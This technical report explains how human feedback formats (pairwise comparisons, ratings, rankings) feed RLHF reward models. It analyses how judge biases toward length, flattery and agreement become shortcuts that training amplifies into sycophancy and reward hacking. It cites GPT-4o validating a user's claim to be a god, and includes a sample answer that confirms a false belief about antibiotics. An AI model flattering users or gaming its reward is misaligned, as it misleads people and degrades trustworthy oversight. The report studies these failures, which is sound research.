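# Pairwise, absolute, and listwise human feedback compared by the shortcuts each invites

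## Feedback formats and how a learner can exploit them

Human feedback consists of people's judgments of an AI model's output. A person may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, rank several, or describe what is wrong with one. Developers use these judgments to compare models and to train them, notably through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. According to Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF developed around goals that are hard to specify. For example, most people can read an answer and react to it, even though nobody can write an exact rule for what makes an answer helpful.

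The developer chooses the form that human feedback takes. The choice matters because some of the mistakes judges make are systematic. A judge may favour an answer because it is long, sounds confident, flatters the reader or comes first on the page. A model trained on the judge's verdicts can then score better by producing more of whatever swayed the judge.

### Four formats and one example

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have the flu and that antibiotics kill the flu virus, then requests help writing a message asking a doctor for antibiotics. The belief is false because antibiotics act on bacteria, not viruses. The chatbot might give any of the following four answers.

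| Answer | Content | Correct | Length | Tone | Agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | States that antibiotics do not work on viruses and offers a two-line message asking about antiviral drugs | Yes | Short | Sure | No |
| B | Praises the user for acting early, confirms the belief and drafts a polished four-paragraph request for antibiotics | No | Long | Sure | Yes |
| C | Explains with many qualifications that antibiotics probably will not help, describes antivirals and drafts a message | Yes | Long | Hesitant | No |
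| D | Supposes that antibiotics might work and drafts a one-line request | No | Short | Hesitant | Yes |

The user's belief is false, so a correct answer cannot agree with it. Length and tone vary independently of correctness. A judge who cares about the facts should rank the correct answers, A and C, above B and D. Whether A is better than C is partly a matter of taste.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers and says which is better. Given A and B, a careful judge picks A, but a careless one may pick B. Either way, the record shows only which answer the judge preferred, not whether either was good. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives on the screen. If the judge is shown B and D, which are both false, the winner will be a false answer.

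In an *absolute rating* the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, perhaps from 1 to 7 on a Likert scale (a set of ordered points) or just a thumbs up or down. B might do well here because it is polished, it does what the user asked, and nothing else on the page shows the judge that a correction was possible. The judge also has to remember what a 5 means from one answer to the next. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that judging an item alone provides no built-in reference point, which makes it hard for people to stay consistent.

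In *listwise feedback*, the judge sees three or more answers and ranks them, picks the best, or picks the best and the worst. A full ranking of four answers contains six pairwise verdicts, so it yields more information than a single comparison. It is also harder for the judge, who must keep four texts in mind.

A *critique* is a written statement of an answer's faults or merits. For B it might read, "This confirms a false belief; the message should ask about antivirals." Only this format, of the four, records a reason, but a training system needs a further step to turn the text into a signal. Kaufmann and colleagues use "critique" differently, for any direct judgment of a single item, often just "good" or "bad", which this report calls an absolute rating. A *rubric* is related to the absolute rating. It is a list of criteria, set in advance, on which the judge scores an answer one by one.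 For the flu request the list might include "corrects the false belief" and "supplies a usable message".

### What the judge sees and what the judge records

When feedback moves from absolute ratings to pairwise comparisons, the judge sees a second answer and records a choice instead of a number. If one answer beats another under one format but loses to it under the other, either change could be responsible.

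Psychologists ran into the same difficulty in research on consumer and personnel decisions. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) distinguish "evaluation mode" (whether people see the options together or one at a time) from "evaluation scale" (the kind of response people give), and credit the distinction to Goldstein and Einhorn (1987). Two designs they describe show why it helps. In one, participants considered ways to settle a dispute between neighbours. Those who saw two settlements together said which was more acceptable, while those who saw them singly rated each on a scale, so the groups differed in both mode and scale. In the other, participants considered candidates for a programming job. Some saw both candidates and some saw one, but everyone named the salary they would pay, so a difference between these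 groups can only come from what they saw.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how experiments on machine-written text were run, has one question on whether evaluators see the output of one system or several at once, and a separate question on the form of their response. Other frameworks combine the two. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), for example, defines absolute feedback as a number attached to one target and relative feedback as a relation between several. These definitions suit the design of learning algorithms, but they leave no obvious place for a judge who sees two answers and scores each of them.

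The grid below includes that case. *Separate evaluation* means judging without seeing alternatives, and *side-by-side evaluation* means judging with alternatives in view, regardless of what the judge records.

| | A choice | A number for each answer | An order | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer in view | Not possible | Score from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7; thumbs up or down | Not possible | Critique of that answer |
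| Two answers in view | Pairwise comparison, with or without ties or degrees | Side-by-side scoring | Same as a choice | Reasons for preferring one |
| Three or more in view | Best, or best and worst | Scores given with the whole list in view | Full ranking | Comments on the set |

Most common practices fall into a few of these cells. Lambert's examples of interfaces that show two answers include Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models and may declare a tie, and an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, with an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Because the number of points is even, the scale has no midpoint and raters can't declare a tie. The scale produces an integer, as a rating does, but the integer compares the two answers rather than scoring either one. Image generators such as Midjourney show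 users several pictures and log which one they select. Chat applications mostly use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

In the hybrid format in the middle of the grid, a judge sees A and B on one screen and gives each its own score, say from 1 to 7. While scoring B, the judge can read A's statement that antibiotics do not work on viruses, and may give B a much lower score as a result. These scores look the same in the file as scores from separate evaluation, so a reader who knows only that a dataset contains "ratings" cannot tell how they were collected.

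Developers also convert one kind of feedback into another after collecting it. Anthropic reduced its eight-point judgments to better-or-worse labels before training the reward model. Builders of training sets can turn scores into pairs by matching the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one, as in the dataset UltraFeedback. If judges scored the answers one at a time, no person ever compared the two answers in a pair.

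Separate evaluations are seldom fully independent. Hsee and colleagues treat separate and joint evaluation as ends of a continuum, because a person who sees options in sequence will remember the earlier ones. An annotator who has just read A will rate B a little differently than someone who hasn't. Thumbs buttons add another complication because pressing them is optional. Metz and colleagues suggest that a press may indicate an unusually good or bad response, and that developers should interpret it in light of how often that user gives feedback.

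### From labels to a trained model

In outline, RLHF takes the following steps.

1. A developer starts with a language model that already follows instructions, has it write answers to many prompts, and collects human judgments of those answers.
2. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the judgments. It is usually a modified copy of the first model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. If judges preferred A to B, training moves A's number up relative to B's.
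3. The model that writes the answers, now called the *policy*, produces fresh answers to a range of prompts. The reward model scores them.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and the cycle repeats.

*Best-of-N* selection is a lighter alternative to the last step. It leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers to a prompt, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Some other methods train the policy directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model. An *LLM judge*, a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person, can also supply the labels in the first step.

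People first judge a limited set of answers, and the reward model then scores answers that no judge has read. Some of these may be on topics that don't appear in the labels, so the model can only rely on features that went with favourable judgments before. If judges of the flu request and many similar ones preferred answers that confirmed what the user believed, the reward model may also give higher scores to answers that agree with the user about tax law.

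### Shortcuts and sycophancy

A *shortcut* is a feature that raises the feedback an answer receives without making the answer better. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general problem in reinforcement learning: designers reward a behaviour because it usually accompanies the real goal, although it has no value in itself. A learner that gets the reward but misses the goal is said to be reward hacking. For example, thorough answers tend to be long, so a hurried judge may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Some of the extra length in answer C carries useful information about antivirals, but in B it carries none, so length is a shortcut only in B. A word count alone cannot distinguish these cases.

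*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or good judgment call for correction. B and D are both sycophantic, and B adds praise. Lambert describes a case from April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. It enthusiastically validated a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Lambert suggests that labels can reinforce this behaviour when they give too much weight to support and confidence relative to accuracy. He considers wordiness and formatting habits comparatively easy to detect and correct in training. He considers sycophancy harder because it reflects human tendencies that developers often do not think to mention in their instructions to annotators.

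A feature that sways judges only slightly may still do more than slight harm because of how training uses the labels. For example, judges might almost always be right when one answer is clearly better, but pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this tendency will score the longer answer slightly higher. Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring answer regardless of the margin, so among equally good candidates it will always keep the longest. Reinforcement learning also favors longer answers, and it can train the policy to write answers longer than any the judges read.

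Judges' random errors largely cancel over many thousands of labels, because one judge misreads A while another misreads B, but a bias that judges share does not. A shared bias is also easy to exploit, because a compliment or an extra paragraph fits almost any prompt, whereas getting the facts right takes different knowledge each time.

The policy cannot control where an answer appears on the page or how lenient its rater is, but either can still distort the reward model if it coincides with some feature of the text. For instance, if the most generous raters handle most of the health questions, the reward model will overrate the style of health answers.

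### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far repeated judgments, by the same or different judges, agree. *Validity* is how far judgments track the quality they are meant to measure. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* distinguishes random errors, which vary from one occasion to the next and lower reliability, from systematic errors, which recur in the same direction and can reduce validity without lowering reliability. If an exam's answer key contains a mistake, for example, the same answers will get the same wrong mark every time. The errors that shortcuts cause are mostly systematic.

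Suppose three judges compare A with B, and none of them knows that antibiotics don't work against viruses. They all take B's assured tone and four tidy paragraphs as signs of competence, and unanimously make the wrong choice, B. A developer who measures only agreement would count this comparison among the best in the dataset. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, warn more generally that consistency among annotators is necessary for showing that their labels are valid but cannot ensure validity, because two observers may share the same prejudice.

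A judge can also be consistent about the wrong thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the usual training pipeline assumes that each judge has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the judges recovers the true signal. Their example is the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". The second annotator might sincerely prefer B to A every time, so asking again would not expose the problem.

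It also matters who judges the answers. A hired annotator can look up the facts about antibiotics, but the user who pressed the thumbs button already held the false belief, and B has just confirmed it. Lambert mentions a related question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy.

Three questions apply to each format. The first is how consistent its judgments are, within one judge and between judges. The second is how much money, reading time, effort and expertise they require. Lambert sketches a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller example of buying preference data from a vendor. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the wide use of comparisons to the belief that people find them easier than scores. Longer lists take more effort per sitting, but they can spread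 the time a judge spends understanding the prompt over more answers. The third question is how easily a learner can raise its reward under the format without writing better answers. A format can do well on the first two questions and still be easy to exploit, as when every judge decides a quick, cheap comparison by length.

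## What comparisons, ratings and rankings record in mathematical terms

Training a reward model requires a rule that links the number the model gives each answer to what the judges recorded. The standard rules all assume that each answer has a hidden score and that judges report on it imperfectly.

### Models for pairs

The oldest of these rules comes from psychology. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), supposed that a person who looks at the same handwriting specimen twice will not get quite the same impression both times. The impressions scatter around a typical value in a bell curve. When the person compares two specimens, the one that makes the better impression at that moment wins, and the person may not answer "equal". Thurstone's law turns the proportion of wins into a distance:

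S1 − S2 = x × √(σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

S1 and S2 are the typical values of the two specimens, and σ1 and σ2 measure how widely impressions of each one scatter. ρ is the correlation between the two deviations within a single judgment. x is the proportion of wins converted to standard deviations of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 84% becomes 1. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that impressions of both specimens scatter equally and that the deviations are uncorrelated, so S1 − S2 = 1.41x in units of σ. A specimen that wins 60% of the time is therefore about 0.36σ above the other.

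The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula in 1952 that is easier to compute. Each answer has a positive strength w, and

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

If w(A) = exp(r(A)), where r can be any number, this becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The curve has nearly the same shape as Thurstone's.

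Most reward models for language models use the Bradley-Terry formula, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of his textbook. The training loss for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected). If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the two scores a good deal. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

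### Models for scores and rankings

The simplest method for ratings is regression. The reward model takes prompt x and answer y and predicts a score r(x, y), and the loss is the squared error (r(x, y) − t)², where t is the judge's rating. Developers often normalise the ratings first by subtracting each judge's average and dividing by that judge's standard deviation. Regression treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, although steps on a Likert scale may not be equal.

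For rankings, the standard choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best answer, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. At each stage, an answer's chance of being next is its share of the remaining strength. For the order A, C, D this gives

P(A, then C, then D) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(C) / (w(C) + w(D)).

The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Lambert cites Starling, an early family of open chat models, as an example of its use.

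### What drops out of a comparison

A rating contains more than the judge's opinion of the answer. In the simplest account it is a sum of four parts:

t = r(x, y) + a + b(x) + noise

Here r(x, y) is what the answer itself contributes, a is the rater's leniency, and b(x) is the easiness of the prompt, meaning the amount by which it raises the scores of all its answers. When one rater compares two answers to the same prompt, a and b(x) raise both sides equally:

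(r(x, y1) + a + b(x)) − (r(x, y2) + a + b(x)) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

Thurstone wrote that a person in a generous mood will see a little more excellence than usual in both handwriting specimens, which makes the correlation ρ positive. He also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse and exaggerates the distance between them. He expected contrast to be slight for things as complex as handwriting. Experiments are needed to tell whether that holds for longer texts.

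A model trained on ratings has to separate r from a and b(x) itself, and it can make mistakes. Suppose answers to recipe questions average 6 points and answers to tax questions average 4 because people enjoy recipes. If recipe answers also contain more numbered lists, the regression may attribute part of the two-point gap to the lists. The policy could then raise its predicted ratings by adding numbered lists to its tax answers. Comparisons between two tax answers don't contain the two-point gap, so they can't cause this mistake.

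Normalising by rater removes leniency only if all raters judge similar material. If one rater receives the worst answers, subtracting that rater's low average makes those answers look ordinary. Subtracting a prompt's average has the same weakness and also requires several rated answers to each prompt.

If one judge scores two answers to the same prompt, subtracting one score from the other cancels the judge's leniency and the prompt's easiness, just as choosing between the answers does. A developer can keep this advantage by training the reward model on the difference between the scores, but loses it by fitting each score separately.

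Dropping b(x) does not harm training, because a policy can't choose its prompts and b(x) adds the same amount to every answer to a given prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

A feature that differs between the two answers remains after the subtraction. If flattery adds 0.4 to r, it adds 0.4 both to the flattering answer's expected rating and to the difference between that answer and a plain one. The subtraction cancels the rater's mood and any quality the two answers share, so when they are equally good, only a shortcut such as flattery is left to decide the comparison.

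### A flattering tone worth 0.4

If two answers are equally good but one has a flattering tone worth 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, the flattering one wins a forced choice with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%. Out of 1,000 comparisons it should win about 600, and the reward model will learn a gap of about 0.4 in favour of flattery. Later training can enlarge the effect.

Suppose one point on a 7-point scale covers one Bradley-Terry unit. If a judge thinks the plain answer deserves a 5.0 and the flattering one a 5.4, the judge records both as 5. If the two answers deserve a 5.3 and a 5.7 instead, the judge records a 5 and a 6. When the unrounded scores for the plain answers are spread evenly between whole numbers, a perfectly consistent judge records a tie for 60% of such pairs. If a point covers two units, the share of ties rises to 80%.

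Real judges are less consistent, which is why the forced choice splits 60 to 40 in the first place. If each rating varies independently by as much as the Bradley-Terry formula implies, ties become less common:

| Judgment | Flattering answer ahead | Tie | Plain answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 60% | Not allowed | 40% |
| 7-point scores, variable judge | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| 7-point scores, perfectly consistent judge | 40% | 60% | 0% |

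Rounding hides the flattery in individual pairs, but much less so in the average. The consistent judge gives the flattering answer one extra point 40% of the time, so its average advantage is still 0.4 points, which a regression on thousands of ratings can detect. Rounding protects against this only when the scores before rounding all fall in similar places between whole numbers, or when a developer uses too few ratings to reveal the average advantage.

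Discarding ties can exaggerate the gap between two answers, because a tie is evidence that they are close. If the developer turns the consistent judge's scores into pairs and discards the ties, 400 of the 1,000 pairs remain. The flattering answer wins all 400, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them would make the gap as large as it could. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer would give the flattering answer 70% of the wins. For the variable judge, discarding ties raises the flattering answer's share only from 60% to 62%. How often human judges tie has to be measured.

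Coarse scales hide real differences too. A useful extra fact worth 0.4 is lost to rounding as often as a compliment worth 0.4. The problem is worst at the top of the scale, where an excellent answer and a good one may both get a 7, and with thumbs buttons it affects most of the range. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, call such ratings saturated and point out that they matter most to systems that depend on ordering the top items correctly. Best-of-N is one such system.

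### How a third answer can change the odds

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the odds between two answers stay the same whatever else is on the list. In its formula, the ratio of A's chance of coming first to B's is w(A) / w(B), which includes no term for any other answer.

The assumption fails when answers resemble each other. Suppose half the judges of the flu request want the user corrected and prefer A, and half want agreement and prefer B. Now add a near copy of B. The model gives all three answers equal strength, so it predicts that each will come first a third of the time. But A will still come first half the time, and B and its copy a quarter each. The odds of A against B have gone from even to 2 to 1, although neither answer has changed. A reward model fitted only to first choices would overrate A relative to the judges' even split between A and B. Fitted to full rankings, it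 would underrate A, giving it about 0.78 times B's strength, because the judges who want agreement pass over A twice, once for B and once for its copy.

A third answer can also give the judge information about the other two. A judge who sees only B and D, the two false answers, may prefer B because it reads better. If A is also on the screen, the judge may notice the error and rank the hesitant D above the confident B. In psychological experiments, decoys have also shifted people's choices between other options. Breaking a ranking into pairs doesn't remove this influence, because the judge formed every pairwise verdict with the whole list in view.

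### Comparisons do not record how much better

A comparison also leaves out how much better one response is than the other, which training may need. When A beats B, the label is the same whether A corrected a dangerous medical error or a comma. Economists call data like this *ordinal* because it records only order, while *cardinal* data also records amounts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using ordinal labels alone can always find the policy a developer would most prefer.

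Their proof needs two prompts and two candidate policies. Policy 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, Policy 2 gives the better answer to the second, and they behave identically everywhere else. Now imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but care about the prompts to different degrees. With some illustrative numbers:

| | Policy 1's advantage on the first prompt | Policy 2's advantage on the second prompt | Preferred policy |
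|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 5 | 1 | Policy 1 |
| Second developer | 1 | 5 | Policy 2 |

Both developers produce the same labels, with Policy 1 winning on the first prompt and Policy 2 winning on the second. An algorithm given the same data must return the same policy, which is wrong for one of the developers. More labels don't help, because they would repeat the same two results.

The theorem matters only if the developer cannot have both improvements. If a third policy gave the better answer to both prompts, ordinal labels would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that trade-offs occur in practice. They tracked 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, and the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher at the end than at the start.

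A defender of Bradley-Terry could reply that real judges are inconsistent, and that their inconsistency reveals the size of the gap between two answers. An answer that wins 88% of the time is further ahead than one that wins 60%. If the formula were exactly right, enough comparisons would recover every difference between answers to the same prompt, and the proof would not apply, since it assumes labels without noise.

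Whitfill and Slocum have two replies to this. The first is that datasets usually contain a single judgment per pair, so nobody observes the 88%. This seems weaker than they suggest, because a reward model pools evidence from similar pairs. Their better reply is that win rates measure how easily judges can tell two answers apart, rather than how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer once a spelling mistake or a piece of dangerous advice is removed, so Bradley-Terry assigns these two improvements about the same value.

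Their remedy is to ask judges how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. The judge still sees both answers, so additive leniency cancels, but the label is now an amount w, and the loss becomes (r(x, y2) − r(x, y1) − w)². They collected about 25,000 such judgments from five annotators, with no money changing hands. The annotators reported that naming an amount added roughly 6 to 10% to the time per pair.

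In the cleanest test, two policies differed on only three prompts, so people could say directly which policy they preferred. Training on prices picked the preferred policy in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO in 83%. Results were more mixed in a test with real chatbot training. On held-out pairs, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% for prices and 51.1% for DPO). Prices did better when pairs were weighted by what people would pay, at 56.7% against 52.8%. When an LLM judge sorted the pairs by kind, the price-trained model was slightly ahead where the difference was substantive and 11 points behind where it was stylistic. That is roughly what one would want if style is often a shortcut. But a judge who enjoys flattery can put a high price on it, and training with squared error will then reproduce that price.

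Some developers have instead used ordinary ratings to estimate how much better one answer is than another. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the chosen answer's score had to exceed the rejected answer's by more when judges thought it much better. In Lambert's illustration, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

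### What each judgment costs and tells

Rating n answers takes n judgments. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, which is 45 for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons in one sitting.

The pairs from one ranking carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons. Ranking four answers produces six pairs. Six separate comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but four answers can be ordered in only 24. One mistake in a ranking can also affect many pairs. If flattery lifts the worst of nine answers to the top, eight of the 36 pairs are wrong. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine answers. According to Lambert, shuffling the resulting pairs into the dataset as if they were independent made the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead kept all the pairs from a prompt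 in one batch and averaged their losses.

Not every possible pair has to be compared, but Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, show that the choice of pairs matters a great deal. If only one comparison links two groups of items, the bound on the error grows with the cube of the number of items. If the set of pairs is sparse but well connected, the bound grows with the square. If no comparison links the groups, comparisons cannot place them on a common scale. In most preference data, no comparisons link answers to different prompts, which is another way to see why b(x) is undetermined.

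Shah and colleagues also measured how noisy the two kinds of judgment are. They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task, and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that the results could be compared directly.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
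|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

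On every task, direct comparisons had less error than comparisons converted from scores. If people compared items by first scoring each one in their heads, the two methods should have done equally well, so people seem to do something different. But the advantage was small on taglines and search results, the two tasks most like judging an AI's answers. Those tasks had no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. The times are for whole tasks, with one response per pair in one version and one per item in the other, so they don't show that a single comparison is faster than a single score.

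A comparison is less noisy than a score but supplies only one bit. To see which matters more, Shah and colleagues fitted Thurstone's model to comparisons from five workers and a regression to scores from five others, repeating this 100 times for three of the tasks. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where both were about equally noisy, scores did slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons gave the better ordering in all three tasks.

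Their theory supports the same conclusion. The expected error shrinks at the same rate for both formats as judgments accumulate, so the choice depends on how noisy each format is, not on the size of the dataset. The theorem can't be used to find the point where the two formats are equally accurate, because its upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. They advise collecting a small sample of each kind of judgment on questions with known answers and measuring the noise.

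### Combining ratings with comparisons

One model can also combine ratings and comparisons. Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of middling quality, whose position the model learns from the data. In their simulations, mixing the two formats had no advantage when both took the same effort and all items mattered equally. Mixing did much better when comparisons took a lot of effort, the top items mattered most, and early ratings determined which items to compare. In one such case, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for the mixture.

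*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives a procedure for finding the best k items in a pool. It treats a thumbs-up as an item beating a threshold and a comparison as one item beating another. The probabilities of both follow a Thurstone-style curve, with a separate accuracy setting for each kind of judgment. After each judgment, the algorithm updates its estimates and searches for the next judgment that would most reduce the expected loss from wrongly including or excluding an item, per unit of budget. Near the end, it switches to judgments that could immediately change the selection.

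An early version of the algorithm favoured ratings too much because they reduced total uncertainty more than comparisons did. Ratings provide information about the average quality of the pool, which cancels out in comparisons. But that average does not affect which items are best, so Goldberger and Rudi instead measured each item against a threshold that moves with the pool.

The method was tested in simulations on pools of 10 to 160 items, with a budget of four units per item. Each rating used one unit and was 75% accurate, while each comparison used two or three and was 85% accurate. The algorithm spent the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, then gradually shifted to comparing the contenders. With ratings alone, the shortfall in quality of the selected items was 1.3 to 16 times as large as with this mixture. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when each used two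 units, but worse when each used three. Spending half the budget on ratings and then half on comparisons came close in some cases, though the adaptive method beat it in 22 of 24.

Goldberger and Rudi also tried evaluators who differed in leniency, half with a high threshold for a thumbs-up and half with a low one. This changed the shortfall by less than 7%. But they assigned lenient and strict evaluators at random, so leniency added noise without favouring any kind of item. If all the evaluators liked flattery, the flattering items would be more likely both to get a thumbs-up and to win their comparisons afterwards.

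## How training enlarges a small bias in the labels

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how a small reward gap, such as the 0.4 in favour of flattery in the earlier example, changes the policy. They first take the reward as given, then trace it back to the judges.

### From a reward gap to a changed policy

A policy that maximised reward without limit could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, or base policy. The best possible policy under this penalty has a known formula:

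π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here π_base(y | x) is the base policy's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the answer's reward. The strength of optimization, β, is high when the penalty is weak. Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Now take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let A be 1 for answers that agree with it and 0 for answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

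rate of agreement after training − rate before = Cov(A, exp(β r)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the answers the base policy writes. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(β r) than corrections do.

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn the same reward, all corrections earn the same reward, and agreement earns 0.4 more. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.4β). If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, the odds start at 3 to 7.

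| Optimization strength β | Odds multiplied by | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.49 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.23 | 49% |
| 5 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 10 | 54.6 | 96% |

The judges' bias is the same in every row. Only the strength of optimization changes.

The effect also depends on the starting rate. Shapira and colleagues point out that it almost disappears when the base policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer. This holds under weak optimization, where a policy that agrees 1% of the time rises only to 1.5% at strength 1. At strength 5 it rises to 6.9%, which is still rare but about seven times the starting rate.

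### Average rewards and extreme ones

When β is small, exp(β r) is close to 1 + β r, and the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where p is the starting rate. This is the mean-gap condition: under weak optimization, agreement increases if agreeing answers earn more on average. In the 30% example at strength 1 it predicts a rise of 8.4 points, close to the exact 9.0.

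When optimization is stronger and rewards vary within a group, average rewards can be a poor guide to which answers training will favour. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are superb and score 3. The average correction scores only 0.15, so weak optimization favours agreement, and at strength 1 the agreement rate rises from 30% to 37%. At strength 2 it falls to 13%, because the exponential gives the superb corrections so much weight. Conversely, a few extremely charming false answers could make a policy more sycophantic even though corrections score higher on average.

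For best-of-N selection the corresponding result is

rate after selection − rate before = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. This formula uses only the order of the scores. If reward is constant within each group, the selected answer agrees whenever at least one of the N candidates does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^N. That is 51% for two candidates and 76% for four, and it would be the same if the gap were 0.001 instead of 0.4.

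Real scores overlap, which weakens the effect. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.4 would raise the rate from 30% to only about 35% with two candidates.

### From the judges' choices to the reward gap

A gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers can only come from *mixed pairs*, which contain one of each. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins each mixed pair. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges correctly and there is enough data, this average equals the gap. For example, if the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning every mixed pair, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

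Agreeing answers can win most mixed pairs without producing a positive gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% endorse something dangerous and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward model scores them slightly lower than corrections on average.

The Bradley-Terry model never fits perfectly, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the misfit reverses the sign of the gap. They also prove that a large enough bias keeps the gap positive despite the misfit. For example, if all probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.4 guarantees a positive gap as long as the model's predictions are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

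Only this part of the argument, the link from judges to reward, depends on pairwise data. The covariance theorem, the mean-gap condition and the best-of-N result hold for any reward, including one learned from ratings or rankings.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one format over another. The formats should be compared by how far their labels place agreeing answers above corrections, but the raw gaps are on different scales. A gap of 0.4 rating points is not the same as a gap of 0.4 in log-odds, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A fair comparison has to hold another quantity fixed, such as the number of candidates in best-of-N or how far the policy moves from its base.

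Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges may favour agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They do not test this conjecture.

### Tests with existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

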